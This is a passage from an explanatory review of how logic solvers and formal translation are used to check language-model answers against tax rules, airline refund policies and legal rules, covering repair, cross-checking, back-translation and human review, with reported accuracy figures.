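The solver's advantage is largest where the question requires calculation. On questions without calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, translating the case into Prolog lowered the models' accuracy by about ten percentage points. When the numbers in the cases were changed, the models lost much more accuracy without the solver than with it. Some models had probably seen the original cases in training. Gemini 3 Pro could pick out their exact wording from near-copies about 90 per cent of the time, after a correction for guessing.

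However, the comparison favours the solver. The correct answers for the changed cases came from running the same handwritten rules that the solver used, so the system with the solver could go wrong only in translating the case. Some of the models' losses may also have come from the new false statements, which misstated the tax by only 1 to 5 per cent.

The gain from a solver also shrinks as models improve. On the original tax calculations, adding a solver raised GPT-4o from 10 to 82 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro from 81 to 88 and GPT-5.1 from 82 to 83. For the stronger models released since, the main benefit of a solver may be a proof that someone can check.

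Some of the benefit also comes from stating the rules clearly, with or without a solver. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks contracts against company policies. Replacing vague policy language with explicit conditions raised accuracy from 76.1 to 84.4 per cent.

### Repairing and comparing translations

Syntax errors are the easiest to repair. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they make systems with solvers brittle. Pan and colleagues returned the solver's error message to the language model and asked for a correction. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) allowed five attempts per formula. With one of the two models they tested, only one of 227 Texas legal rules still had no usable translation. But this kind of repair would not fix the airline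 program that lacks its exception, because the program's syntax is correct.

Another remedy is to have the model translate the problem several times and compare the results. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer from o3 only if two of its programs agreed, wrong answers fell from 15 to 9 and correct ones from 75 to 65. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 17 to 12 per cent. Two programs by the same model can agree because they contain the same mistake.

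Amazon's service has three language models translate the chatbot's answer, and by default it approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the solver can prove it from the policy. An and colleagues tested it on 1,689 decisions about whether an answer followed from a document, using policies that the system had translated without human help. They report a "soundness" of 99.4 per cent, meaning that 0.6 per cent of all decisions were wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. The service approved only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers, and 10 of its 179 approvals (5.6 per cent) were wrong.

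| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, no solver | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

Its approvals were therefore only slightly more reliable than those of a language model working alone, which approved almost four times as many correct answers.

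*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses a solver to sort different translations of the same sentence by strictness, instead of counting votes. For the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated," one translation might demand certificates from both computers and a signed token, another only the certificates, and a third any valid credentials. Starting from the strictest, a language model judges whether the extra requests that the next translation admits would still satisfy the sentence. The search stops at the first "no." A mistaken "no" leaves a rule that is too strict, and only a mistaken "yes" can let in a request that the sentence forbids.

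In 20 cases that experts judged, this method never chose a rule that was too loose, while majority voting did so in 25 per cent of them. Twenty cases are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 14 per cent, and Acar and Goldweber found at least three such errors among 152 further statements. The method suits access control, where a rule that is too strict does less harm than one that is too loose. Airline refund rules have no safe side to err on, because a rule that is too strict denies passengers money they are owed.

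### Translating back

Amrollahi and colleagues check a translation by reversing it. A language model translates a legal rule into logic, then the logic back into English, then that English into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a language model identifies the faulty step and the system redoes it, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested this on Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45 and 67 per cent of the rules passed before any repair, depending on the model and the type of law, and between 79 and 86 per cent passed afterwards. When Claude looked for the faults in GPT-5.2's translations, 91 per cent of the traffic rules and 95 per cent of the wildlife rules passed after repair.

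A rule that passes the check may still be mistranslated. A separate language model compared the English versions and found a large difference in meaning for about 16 per cent of the rules that passed, although its judgements were unreliable. Exceptions were one recurring cause of failure, because the translation back into English sometimes turned an exception into an ordinary statement and the next step then inverted its meaning.

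An exception is harder to catch if the first translation omits it. The airline's general rule would be translated into a formula, then back into the sentence "You get no refund if your flight operated and you did not travel", and then into the same formula again. The two formulas match, so the check passes. Someone would have to compare the sentence with the whole policy to notice the missing exception.

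*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a check that uses fixed rules of meaning to compare a formula with the possible readings of a sentence, and abstains if the result is inconclusive. This check would presumably certify the airline's general rule, which correctly translates its own sentence. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* proposes testing a program on concrete cases, which could expose the gap, but only if one case involves a passenger who was denied boarding.

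### Human review

People can find missing exceptions because they can read the whole document and ask its authors what they meant. Amazon's service shows reviewers each rule in English built from templates, so that a language model cannot introduce new errors at this stage. It also generates test cases and warns about contradictory rules and unused variables.

An and colleagues spent several hours revising the translation of Ryanair's policy and compared results before and after on 62 test questions and statements. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because only about a third of the tests were held out during the revision. The reviewers also found ambiguities that no translator could have resolved. For example, the policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear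 whether this applies to passengers who still took the flight.

Longer documents take more work to check. Amazon's system turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules. At a minute per rule, a reviewer would need about 24 hours to check them, and would also have to read the 274 pages to find any exceptions the system had left out.
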